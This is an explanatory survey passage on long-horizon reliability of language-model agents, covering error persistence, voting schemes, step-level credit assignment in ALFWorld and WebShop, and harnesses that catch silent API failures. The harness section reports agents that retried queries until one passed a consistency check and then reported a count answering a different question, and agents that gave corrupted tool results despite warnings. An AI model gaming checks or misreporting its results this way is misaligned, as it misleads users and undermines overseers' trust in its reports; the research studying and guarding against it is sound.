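A mistake can persist without leading to any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a ledger one record at a time and begin each line with a count of the records so far. Left alone, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count by 10 in one of the model's own lines, at around step 100. After another 16 to 20 steps, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs.

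In those later steps the model correctly added 1 to a wrong number, so its turn accuracy, as Sinha and colleagues define it, would have been perfect. Similarly, every command the Northfield agent issued after step 3 was correct for the account it had opened.

The model did use the correct count when it was available. When a line stating the correct count preceded every message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. Serval also put a block of irrelevant text before each record, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. There were no errors when the correct count was added after the irrelevant text.

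Stating the correct count only once, after the first error, was less reliable. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never returned to the correct count, and four recovered but later made another error. The experimenter's code supplied the correct count, so a real system would need its own reliable record of the state.

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) found a similar benefit in tasks closer to office work, such as tracking a budget or the stock in several warehouses over 100 turns. Şenol set the difficulty separately for each model and kept it constant. With the whole conversation in view, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns. When a program supplied the correct current state in place of the conversation, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. This replacement also shortened the text and removed the model's own answers, so the comparison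 doesn't show which change mattered most.

Şenol also looked for warning signs that a monitor could compute without knowing the right answer. Agreement between repeated answers to the same question and the logical coherence of the reasoning both fell far less than accuracy did. The wording of the repeated answers became more alike, perhaps because they all started from the same wrong state. None of these measures gave a reliable early warning across models, although those that required repeated answers were complete only for GPT-4o-mini.

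### Testing the constant error rate

The horizon formula makes one prediction that doesn't depend on *p*. Dividing the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon gives:

ln(0.5) / ln(0.8) = 3.1

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes both horizons for leading models. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. If the error rate per minute of human work had been constant, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

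The gap doesn't show that the error rate changes within a task, because METR's tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are hard for a model and half are easy, with a constant error rate in each half and 50% horizons of 10 minutes for the hard tasks and 1,000 minutes for the easy ones. Over the whole set, success falls to 80% at about 7 minutes, because the model soon starts failing the hard tasks. It doesn't fall to 50% until about 49 minutes, when the model fails nearly all the hard tasks but still completes nearly all the easy ones. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is therefore almost 7, even though the formula holds exactly for every task.

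METR also reads both horizons off a fitted curve. It records success or failure on tasks of many lengths and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the logarithm of the length. If *t* is the length of a task and *H*₅₀ the 50% horizon, the curve is:

success rate = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*H*₅₀)^β]

Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives a ratio of 4^(1/β) between the two horizons. The ratio therefore reflects β, the steepness of the whole curve, which every task affects, including those far from either horizon. A constant error rate also produces a curve that is not logistic. Its ratio is 3.1, while a logistic curve with the same height and slope at the 50% point would give 2.7. That difference is too small to explain a ratio of 11, so mixed difficulty, or an error rate that really does change, must explain most of the gap.

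The formula also rules out recovery from mistakes, but an agent can write a faulty program, run it, fix the fault and still succeed. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, METR attributes the growth in its horizons mainly to better reliability and error recovery.

A better test would repeat steps of equal difficulty in one long task and look only at runs without an earlier error. Serval's ledger comes close to this. The model also had to recognise records it had seen before. Counting only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the run, it made 3 recognition errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps after it, a rate more than ten times as high. But this comparison rests on only eight errors, and the later steps were harder because some of the repeated records had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey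 of work on long tasks, concludes that no theory can yet predict how performance declines with length.

### A million steps without an error

If errors per step can't be eliminated, a system can try to catch each one before the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

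Each move was a separate call to a language model with a fresh context. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. No call had a record of earlier errors, so self-conditioning could not occur. But a wrong position would have passed into the next call, and nothing in the prompt would have revealed the error.

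To prevent this, the system asked for several answers to each step and accepted one only when it was *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose the right answer comes up with probability *p*, and a single wrong answer takes the rest, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so the swapped sequence is less probable by a factor of [(1 − *p*)/*p*]^*k*. Since all winning and losing sequences pair up in this way:

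P(step correct) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*]

If errors are independent across steps, the chance of a perfect *N*-step run is the chance that one step is correct after voting, raised to the power *N*. When each vote is correct with probability *p* = 0.99, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, so each extra vote the winner must lead by makes an error about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead *k* | Errors per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of a perfect run |
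|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

Raising *k* from 3 to 4 adds about one vote per step. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model that got roughly one answer in a thousand wrong. With *k* = 3, it completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly. An ordinary program can also solve the puzzle, so the result is valuable because it shows that unreliable steps can be combined into a reliable procedure.

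The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but Meyerson and colleagues found that they were not entirely independent. One step needed 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than expected by chance, especially when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) were wrong. The system therefore discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asked again, which reduced these shared errors.

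### When votes repeat the same mistake

Voting favours the most common answer, so it helps only if that answer is right. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The models made almost no errors on most moves, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few moves in the larger puzzles.

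If each sample has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by 3 selects the right answer in 23% of cases, and voting until one leads by 10 selects it in less than 2%. The wrong Northfield account could win a vote in a similar way, since each new sample would read the same two search results, and the account at the top would win if most of them picked it.

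Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, keeps the small steps but looks ahead when the first answers disagree. The model works out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the votes for the current move come from these sequences. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. On a puzzle with 168 moves, o4-mini never finished with single answers. It finished in 16% of runs with voting and in 56% with LEAD. Different moves were difficult for different models, so combining votes from several models might also help.

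Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on the running sum, which hardly improved the results. At each turn, they took several answers from Gemma3-12B, using about as many tokens altogether as one answer with step-by-step reasoning, and kept the most common sum. If each answer were wrong independently in 5% of turns, a majority of five would be wrong in only about 0.1%, and the model's horizon would grow from about 14 steps to about 600. The actual improvement was far smaller, so the answers must have shared most of their errors.

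Sinha and colleagues' set-up differed from Meyerson and colleagues' in ways that would produce shared errors. All the answers at a given turn came from the same long history, so they shared its length and any mistakes in it. Once a wrong total won a vote, it became the starting point for every later answer. When the model had to add two words per turn without writing out its reasoning, it also failed so often that the right total may not have been the most common answer. Sinha and colleagues did not test these causes separately.

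Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment included both kinds of step in one system. In its hardest version, separate calls with a fresh context did the arithmetic and voted on each result, while a single model with the full history carried the four numbers between calls. Voting corrected most of the arithmetic slips, such as subtracting the wrong multiple of 2^32. Most of the remaining failures came from the model that carried the numbers. Seven long runs skipped the same eight of the 64 rounds, which would hardly ever happen if the errors were independent. Once that model passed on a wrong number, the run failed even if all the arithmetic was correct.

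## Household tasks with one reward at the end

A program can check every total in a running sum, but many agent tasks are scored only at the end. Researchers often train language-model agents for such tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household presented to the agent only as text. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as putting a hot potato on the countertop or examining an object under a lamp.

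The agent starts with a list of the furniture and appliances in the room. It has to go to a drawer or fridge and open it to see what is inside, so most tasks begin with a search. It types commands such as "take potato 1" and reads a short reply to each. In the usual training set-up, it has up to 50 steps, and a run scores 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise.

The environment replies "Nothing happens" to a command that can't work, without giving a reason, and confirms any command that works as usual, even if it doesn't help with the task. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a hot cup, in which two trained agents each heated a mug. This is not strictly a silent failure, because a reader who compared the trace with the task would notice the mug, but the outcome reward shows only that the run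 failed.

Shridhar and colleagues trained their own agent with DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner reaches. In a visual version of the household, the agent completed 19% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 6% for an agent trained to copy a similar number of expert recordings. A reinforcement learning agent in ALFWorld learns only from the final score.

### The same credit for every step

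The usual training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The policy attempts the same task several times, and each run's score counts only relative to the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this formula for run *i*, where *r*ᵢ is its score:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

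*A*ᵢ is called the advantage. In agent tasks, every step of the run gets the same advantage. Training makes the run's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose eight agents try to heat a potato and two succeed. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so:

each step of a successful run: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73

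each step of a failed run: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

If one of the successful agents opened the same empty cabinet four times before it found the potato, each of the four openings gets +1.73. If a failed agent found the potato, heated it and then ran out of steps, finding the potato gets −0.58.

GRPO can still learn from such a group. The credits for an action that occurs once in every run cancel out, while an action that occurs in both successful runs and only two failed ones gets 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3 in total. Over enough groups, useful actions get more total credit than others. But the credit for a single step is very noisy, as it was in the long mazes. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how often steps are wrongly rewarded or penalized in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*. Early in ALFWorld training, about 65% of the steps in successful runs made no progress towards the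 goal, while 22% of the steps in failed runs made progress.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also give very hard tasks an outsized influence on training, because a single success among eight runs gets an advantage of 2.65. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, therefore also consider a version without the division.

If all eight agents fail, every score equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, but training programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every step gets an advantage of zero. One agent may have been standing at the microwave with the potato when its steps ran out, and another may have spent all 50 steps checking what it was carrying, but GRPO gives both runs the same credit. The advantages are also zero when all eight agents succeed.

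At the start of training, most groups can be like this. In Fan and colleagues' first iteration, all the runs failed in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description, all the runs failed in 14 of 16. Their untrained policy completed 7.6% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms. If every run had that chance of success, all eight would fail with probability:

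(1 − 0.076)^8 = 0.53

That would be 8 or 9 groups out of 16, which matches the actual number. For WebShop, where the untrained policy succeeded 4.4% of the time, the same formula gives only 11 groups. Part of the gap may arise because the tasks vary in difficulty, so successes cluster in the easier ones and more groups have none.

These groups still had some effect on training. The program subtracted 0.1 for any output that was not a valid action, so the policy could learn from them to write valid commands, but not where to find potatoes.

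### Three ways to give steps their own credit

One remedy is a critic, a second network that learns to predict the final score from any point in a run. A step that raises the prediction earns credit, much as in RUDDER. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the best-known method that uses a critic. GRPO omits it to save computation, since a critic is typically as large as the policy. A critic learns from the same final scores as the policy, so it can't help much until some runs succeed. After that, it can apply what it learned from one task to another, even one where all eight runs fail.

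Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, compares different actions taken from the same state. All eight runs start in the same room with the same objects, so they often pass through identical states. GiGPO collects every action the agents took from one such state, discounts each run's final score by the number of steps remaining, and standardises the results as in the GRPO formula. It then adds this step credit to the ordinary advantage.

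In their example, one WebShop agent opens the second product on a results page, goes back, opens the first product and buys it, which is correct. Another agent turns to the next page of results and never finds the product. If the purchase comes right after the first product is opened and the discount is 0.95 per step, the numbers are:

| Action on the results page | Discounted score | Step credit |
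|---|---|---|
| Open the first product (right) | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Open the second product (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.60 |
| Turn the page | 0 | −1.41 |

The order is right, but opening the wrong product still earns positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

Cheng and colleagues' method, GraphGPO, combines all eight runs into one map, with a point for every state and an arrow for every step. A step's credit depends on the shortest route on the map from the state it reaches to a successful end, and that route may combine parts of several runs. Suppose one agent goes straight to the fridge and later fails, while another reaches the fridge after a detour and succeeds. The failed agent's first step then gets more credit than the successful agent's. A step into a state with no recorded route to success gets the least credit.

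*Back to the Definition* (2026), which proposes a rival method based on a similar map, calls this way of assigning credit a heuristic because it assumes that good actions shorten the distance to the goal. The agent may also have been unlikely to find a route that looks short in hindsight.

Both methods need at least one successful run, so neither adds anything when all eight runs fail. They also need to recognise when two states are the same. WebShop's page text doesn't show which options the agent has selected, as Fan and colleagues point out, so two pages with the same text can lead to different purchases. Some states rarely recur. According to *TRIAGE* (2026), GiGPO would reduce to plain GRPO in a question-answering task whose state includes retrieved documents.

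*TRIAGE* instead uses a language model with 8 billion parameters as a judge. For each step, the judge reads up to five steps before and after it, without seeing how the run ended, and assigns the step one of four roles. Direct progress earns +1, useful exploration +0.5, a harmless waste of time −0.1, and a harmful or needlessly repeated step −0.5. Opening a drawer for the first time counts as exploration even if it is empty, because it rules out one place. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the training program multiplies these scores by 0.2 and adds them to the GRPO advantage.

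*TRIAGE* compares all these kinds of credit except GraphGPO's on a policy with 7 billion parameters. The table gives average success rates, with a standard deviation of about 2 to 4 points across training runs.

| Method | Source of step credit | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| PPO | separate critic | 81.7% | 71.5% |
| Value baseline | critic that shares the policy's network | 85.2% | 70.8% |
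| GiGPO | recurring states | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Role judge | language model | 87.5% | 77.2% |

The shared critic helped in ALFWorld but hardly at all on WebShop. When a WebShop agent clicks an option it has already selected, the page barely changes, so the critic couldn't distinguish the useful click from the repeat. The judge could distinguish them because its input included the earlier clicks.

When the same 8-billion-parameter model judged steps without reasoning first, success fell below that of plain GRPO, to 76.8% in ALFWorld and 65.4% on WebShop. On steps labelled by hand, this version usually missed harmful steps in successful runs. Those steps matter most because GRPO rewards them. Removing the penalty for harmful steps eliminated 6.1 of the 7.9 points that the reasoning judge had added in ALFWorld.

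### A judge that needs no training

Fan and colleagues wanted a judge that would work for any task without step labels or training of its own. They used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability. One round of training works as follows:

1. The policy attempts each of 16 tasks eight times.
2. A program writes each run as a list of actions and replies. The last line states whether the agent completed the task.
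3. For every step, the judge gives the probability *p* that it made progress towards completing the task, considering everything earlier in the log.
4. The program standardises *p* and adds it to the GRPO advantage with a weight *w*.

The step credit *c* and the new advantage are:

*c* = (*p* − μ) / max(σ, 0.1)

new advantage = GRPO advantage + *w* × *c*

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *p* over all the steps of the eight runs, and *w* is 1 in ALFWorld. The lower limit of 0.1 stops the formula from inflating tiny differences. Because the formula compares steps rather than final scores, it assigns credit even when every run fails. In the nine ALFWorld groups without a success, steps in which the agent went somewhere new, or opened or handled something, made up 21% of all steps but 93% of the top tenth by credit.

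After 150 rounds, GRPO alone completed 66.3% of tasks in familiar rooms, and GRPO with the judge completed 90.0%, a gain of 23.7 points (95% interval: 17.3 to 30.3). In rooms that had not appeared in training, the gain was 29.2 points. Each figure averages three training runs per method.

GRPO with the judge outscored GiGPO by a smaller margin, 6.3 points in new rooms and 3.7 in familiar ones, though the interval for familiar rooms included zero. On two-object tasks in familiar rooms, it scored 66.7% against GiGPO's 81.1%.

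To test whether any step score would be enough, Fan and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule. A step scored 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. The policy learned to look around, examine things and check what it was carrying, all of which scored 1. After 60 rounds, it completed 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% with the judge. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the differences are large.

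### Browsing instead of buying

On WebShop, the same formula would have taught the agent not to buy anything. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so the judge gave purchases an average score of 0.08, compared with 0.46 for searches and 0.20 for all steps. Purchases therefore got negative credit and searches got positive credit, although an agent that never buys can't complete any task. In a short trial, runs ending in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128 within three rounds.

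The fault came from comparing purchases with searches, so the judge could have scored all of those purchases correctly. Unlike RUDDER's step rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged, Fan and colleagues add their credit as an extra reward, which they acknowledge can change what the policy finally learns.

They solved this by comparing each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases and searches with searches. The credits for each kind then add up to zero, so only the final score affects how often the agent learns to buy. They also reduced the weight from 1 to 0.3, because at full weight the agent was slow to learn to buy. With both changes, success rose from 59.1% to 72.2%.

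Most of the shopping goals in that test had also appeared in training. On goals kept out of training, the rise was smaller, from 69.2% to 77.0%. These figures come from one training run per method.

Fan and colleagues could detect the problem before training by checking which kinds of action scored above average in the first round. That check works only if someone already knows which actions complete the task, which is obvious in a shop but may not be in a business process with dozens of possible commands.

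The evidence for the large gains in ALFWorld is also limited. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. The judge is proprietary, and its unknown training data may have included solutions to ALFWorld tasks.

The judge also knows how each run ended. Fan and colleagues found that the kind of step explained 39% of the variation in the ALFWorld scores and the outcome only 7%, so the judge was not simply repeating the result. On WebShop, however, they instruct it to use the result when deciding whether the agent opened the right product. The scores therefore don't show how well the judge would monitor a run in progress. Training may not require a judge that knows the outcome, since the one in *TRIAGE* helped without it.

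### Running a step again

Better training results don't show that the highest-scoring steps were the ones that mattered. In a simulator, researchers can test whether a step mattered by executed replay, in which they restore a run to that step, change the action, and run it forward again to compare outcomes. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, used executed replay in ALFWorld to audit several kinds of step score, but not those from Fan and colleagues' judge.

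For each step, Zhang compared the original action with four alternatives, using the same fixed policy for everything that followed:

effect of the step = success rate after the original action − average success rate after the four alternatives

The original action also has to run again. The policy chooses its later actions partly at random, so an action that once led to failure may lead to success the next time.

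Zhang took four steps from each of 43 runs and ran each of the five actions forward 16 times. A second bank of results repeated all of this with new random seeds:

43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2 = 27,520 continuations

The two banks would agree closely if 16 continuations were enough to measure each step's effect. Their Pearson correlation, which reflects the size of the effects, was 0.736 (1 would be perfect agreement), but their Spearman correlation, which reflects only how the steps rank by effect, was 0.330. This could happen if a few large effects appear in both banks while chance determines the ranking of the many small ones.

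With only 16 continuations, a success rate near one half has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/16) = 0.125, so a step that changes the chance of success by 5 percentage points is impossible to detect. In the second bank, only 3 of the 172 steps had an effect that Zhang could distinguish from zero. The order of steps within a single run was more reliable. Excluding ties, the banks agreed on which step had the higher value in 103 of 150 pairs.

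The consistency of replay results limits how closely scores can match them. With three continuations per action, a 72-billion-parameter judge's scores had a median within-run correlation of 0.114 with the replay results, which is weak but probably not due to chance.

Zhang also tested whether scores help to choose where to intervene in a failed run. For each of 30 failures, Zhang used a score to choose one of four steps, the first bank to choose the most successful alternative action there, and the second bank to measure how well that action did. One score picked out the step where the policy had been least confident, and another the step whose action looked least likely in hindsight. With either score, the success rate was 8.54 points higher than when the original action was repeated at the same step.

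The gain could mean that the scores identify the important steps, or it could come from trying four alternatives and keeping the best, which might help at almost any step. Zhang therefore applied the same procedure to randomly chosen steps. The success rate was 3.33 points higher at the steps chosen using the two scores than at the random ones, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. This doesn't settle the question, because the data fit both no advantage and a substantial one. The two scores gave the same step in 23 of the 30 runs, so their matching results are not independent evidence.

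A small training experiment was also inconclusive. Zhang took a policy that completed 77 of 128 test tasks and trained it for six more updates, once with a step score that used hindsight information and once with that information removed. The version with hindsight then completed 70 tasks, and the version without it completed 72. Only 7 of 96 groups in the hindsight version contained both successes and failures, so the score had little chance to make a difference. Groups without this mix, which provide no signal, can evidently remain common long after the first round.

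Executed replay requires a system that can return to an earlier state. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Chenchen Zhang (2026) proves that comparing two branches gives an unbiased estimate of a step's effect if both start from the same full state, including its hidden parts, and continue under the same conditions. Giving the model the same text again may not be enough, because the underlying database may have changed.

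Without such a comparison, a log may not even show whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose a clerk sends some customers form A and others form B, depending on a phone call that the log doesn't record, and every case ends well. Form B might have worked for everyone, while form A would have failed for the customers who got B, or the reverse might be true. The log would be the same either way, so no judge could tell from it which form is better.

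### How inexact scores can still help

Scores can improve training even if they rank the steps of a run wrongly. For a given history *h*, training needs to know which action *a* is better. Adding the same number *b*(*h*) to the scores of all the actions available at that point doesn't change the expected update. If π(*a*|*h*) is the probability that the policy takes action *a*, and ∇ stands for the change with respect to the policy's weights, the added part is:

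Σ π(*a*|*h*) × ∇log π(*a*|*h*) × *b*(*h*) = *b*(*h*) × ∇Σ π(*a*|*h*) = *b*(*h*) × ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the better action scores +0.1 and the worse one −0.1 at both step 3 and step 20. Adding 5 to both scores at step 20 gives +5.1 and +4.9. A ranking of steps by score would then put step 20 far above step 3, whichever action the agent took, but the expected update is the same as before. The larger scores only make the update noisier. As Haiyue Zhang notes, useful learning therefore doesn't require the scores to rank the steps correctly.

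The scores for individual actions can also be quite inaccurate. Let δ be the difference between a step's true credit and its GRPO credit, and let *c* be the judge's score. Adding λ*c* to the GRPO credit changes the average squared error, as *TRIAGE* shows for scores or differences that average zero, by:

λ² × average of *c*² − 2λ × average of *c*δ

A score *c* that correlates only weakly with δ can reduce the error at a low weight and increase it at a higher one. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.2, a weight of λ = 0.2 changes the error by 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04, a 4% reduction. A weight of λ = 0.5 changes it by 0.25 − 0.20 = +0.05, which makes the credit worse.

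Some of the benefit may come from wasting fewer steps. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 17% of the GRPO agents' steps had no effect, and another 43% returned to places they had already visited. With the judge, those shares fell to 3% and 24%, and the share of steps that went somewhere new rose from 14% to 38%. An agent limited to 50 steps is more likely to find the potato if it stops reopening the same cabinet, even if no single opening caused an earlier run to fail.

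## Agents that accept wrong tool results

An agent in ALFWorld can trust what it reads, so if a reply mentions a potato in the fridge, there is one. Agents that work with real software often get their information through an API, which lets one program request data from another. An API can correctly answer a different question from the one the agent asked.

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi study a simple case of this. Suppose an agent has to count the tumour samples in a catalogue that passed quality control. The documentation gets the name of the tissue filter slightly wrong, so the agent uses a name that the API doesn't recognise. The API ignores that filter and counts every sample that passed quality control. Its reply is well formed, carries the usual success code and contains a plausible number, which the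 agent reports.

### How APIs drop part of a request

Dip and colleagues sent deliberately flawed requests to 15 public research APIs. Ten of them responded to at least one plausible but wrong filter name by returning exactly the unfiltered count, without a warning. The worst error came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, or 691 times the correct number. The wildlife database iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error that would be much harder to notice.

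Three APIs ignored a filter if its value contained a typo. Six of the 14 APIs that could be tested for page size returned fewer results per page than requested, again without an error. Altogether, 11 of the 15 APIs failed silently on at least one of these mistakes. The survey shows how many APIs can fail this way, but not how often agents make the mistakes that trigger the failures.

Commercial APIs have the same problem. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service that returned a success code with every reply, whether or not the request used the service's own terms. With those terms, it found 28,417 vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. It found none when the request said "vice_president" instead of "vp". When the employee range had a hyphen instead of a comma, it found 160,884, the same number as with no range.

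Li and colleagues tested endpoints from 27 vendors and found that whether a bad request failed silently depended on where the vendor had documented the rule it broke. If the API's machine-readable description contained the rule, such as a list of allowed values, the request produced an error in all 111 tests. If the rule appeared only in a sentence for human readers, 44 of 61 bad requests failed silently. All the calls went through Monid, a company all four authors are affiliated with, and rejections by Monid's own software counted as errors, so the vendors themselves might not have rejected all 111 requests.

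Twelve language models then used some of these APIs for ordinary tasks. They noticed the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they told the user that no such records existed. One set of terms appeared in the documentation only as examples, and the models got them wrong in all 88 attempts. Once the machine-readable description listed the allowed terms, the models made no such errors in 89 attempts.

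### Checking a count against other counts

An agent can't always rely on the vendor to fix the description, but the harness can test the reply. It uses an invariant, a relation that must hold whenever a system has done a step correctly, so a program can test it without knowing the right answer. For two conditions A and B, the invariant is:

*N*(A and B) + *N*(A and not B) = *N*(A)

Here *N* is the number of records the API reports. Suppose the catalogue holds 400 samples, of which 120 passed quality control (A), 150 came from tumours (B), and 45 meet both conditions.

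| What the API does | A and B | A and not B | Sum | A alone | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies both filters | 45 | 75 | 120 | 120 | passes |
| Ignores the tissue filter | 120 | 120 | 240 | 120 | fails |
| Ignores the quality filter | 150 | 250 | 400 | 400 | passes |
| Also counts "tumour margin" as "tumour" | 55 | 65 | 120 | 120 | passes |

If the API ignores the tissue filter, it does so in both queries, so the sum is twice the count for A alone. The test could then pass only if no sample had passed quality control, in which case the reported count of zero would be correct.

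When the API ignores the quality filter, the test passes even though the count of 150 is wrong. The harness therefore repeats the test with the conditions swapped, checking whether the tumour samples that passed quality control and those that didn't add up to all tumour samples. The API returns 150 for all three counts, so the fault shows up as a sum of 300 against a total of 150. Testing both conditions takes four extra queries, and testing three takes six.

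No version of the test detects the mistake with "tumour margin", because the API makes it consistently. The test can also raise a false alarm. If five of the 120 samples had no recorded tissue type, a correct API might return counts of 45 and 70, which add up to 115 instead of 120.

Dip and colleagues built this test into a harness called SilentGuard, which handles a count as follows:

1. If the count passes the test, the agent receives it unchanged.
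2. If it fails, the harness sends the same request again and tests the new reply.
3. If that fails too, the harness removes the count from the reply and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count cannot be determined.
4. If the agent still answers with a count that didn't pass, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it records the answer as "cannot be determined".

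### Evidence, permission and enforcement

To find out which parts of this procedure matter, Dip and colleagues wrote 36 counting questions about 400 invented records, so no model could know the answers from its training data. They built six kinds of fault into the catalogue, including the ignored filter, and kept each one active for the whole run, so repeating a query produced the same wrong number. The table gives averages for seven models with publicly available weights.

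| What the harness does | Wrong answers, last filter ignored | Wrong answers, all six faults | Right answers, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent if the test fails | 82.7% | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and a prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 23.8% | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count if the test fails | 1.6% | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 in runs without a fault to 0.43 in runs with the warning, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they usually reported the number anyway. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found similar behaviour with web search, code execution and helper models. Agents sometimes questioned a corrupted result and mentioned the correct value, but still gave the corrupted one as their answer. None of the 14 models tested consistently rejected corrupted results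 from all three tools.

The warning was much more effective when agents were also allowed to abstain. The questions told the agent to return a number, so some agents may have thought they had to give one. But when a prompt allowed abstention and warned about unreliable APIs without giving any test results, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. With both the test's warning and permission to abstain, error rates ranged from 0 to 59% across models. When the harness withheld the count, no model gave more than 3.7% wrong answers.

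In a second experiment, a language model judged each reply with or without the results of the extra queries. Its verdict either went to the agent as advice or could make the harness block the count. Without the query results, 71.7% of answers were wrong when the judge advised and 70.8% when it could block. This fits the limit on passive monitoring, since nothing in the reply distinguished a wrong count from a right one. With the query results, 71.2% of answers were still wrong when the judge advised, but only 6.1% were wrong when it could block.

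Hiding the failed count also mattered. In another version, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the test but left the failed count visible. Wrong answers averaged 8.8% and reached 24.8% for one model. In about half of these cases, the agent tried other queries until one passed, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

Three GPT-5.6 models from OpenAI gave wrong answers in 59.0 to 89.4% of faulty runs without a guard and in at most 1.4% with SilentGuard. A warning reduced the highest error rate from 89.4% to 11.3% but did not work well for the other two models. When the models had to run the consistency test themselves, they gave few wrong answers but answered only 20.4% of the questions correctly when there was no fault. These runs were on a private company platform, so outsiders can't inspect the logs.

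### The cost of withholding

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. Under the six faults, agents with SilentGuard replied "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs and gave the right count in 2.4%. Unguarded agents gave the right count in 16.4%.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs λ points, and "cannot be determined" is worth nothing. The two systems do equally well when:

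16.4 − 74.0λ = 2.4 − 1.7λ, so λ = 0.19

Withholding is therefore better if the harm from a wrong count is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a right one. It may also be better than letting the agent use what it received. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that repeatedly got misleading tool results could do worse than agents that got no tool evidence.

The 1.7% figure applies to the kinds of fault the test was designed to detect. After finishing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. On these faults, SilentGuard reduced wrong counts from 61.1% to 24.5%, but right counts also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong counts came from faults that passed the test, such as a search that matched only the stem of a word.

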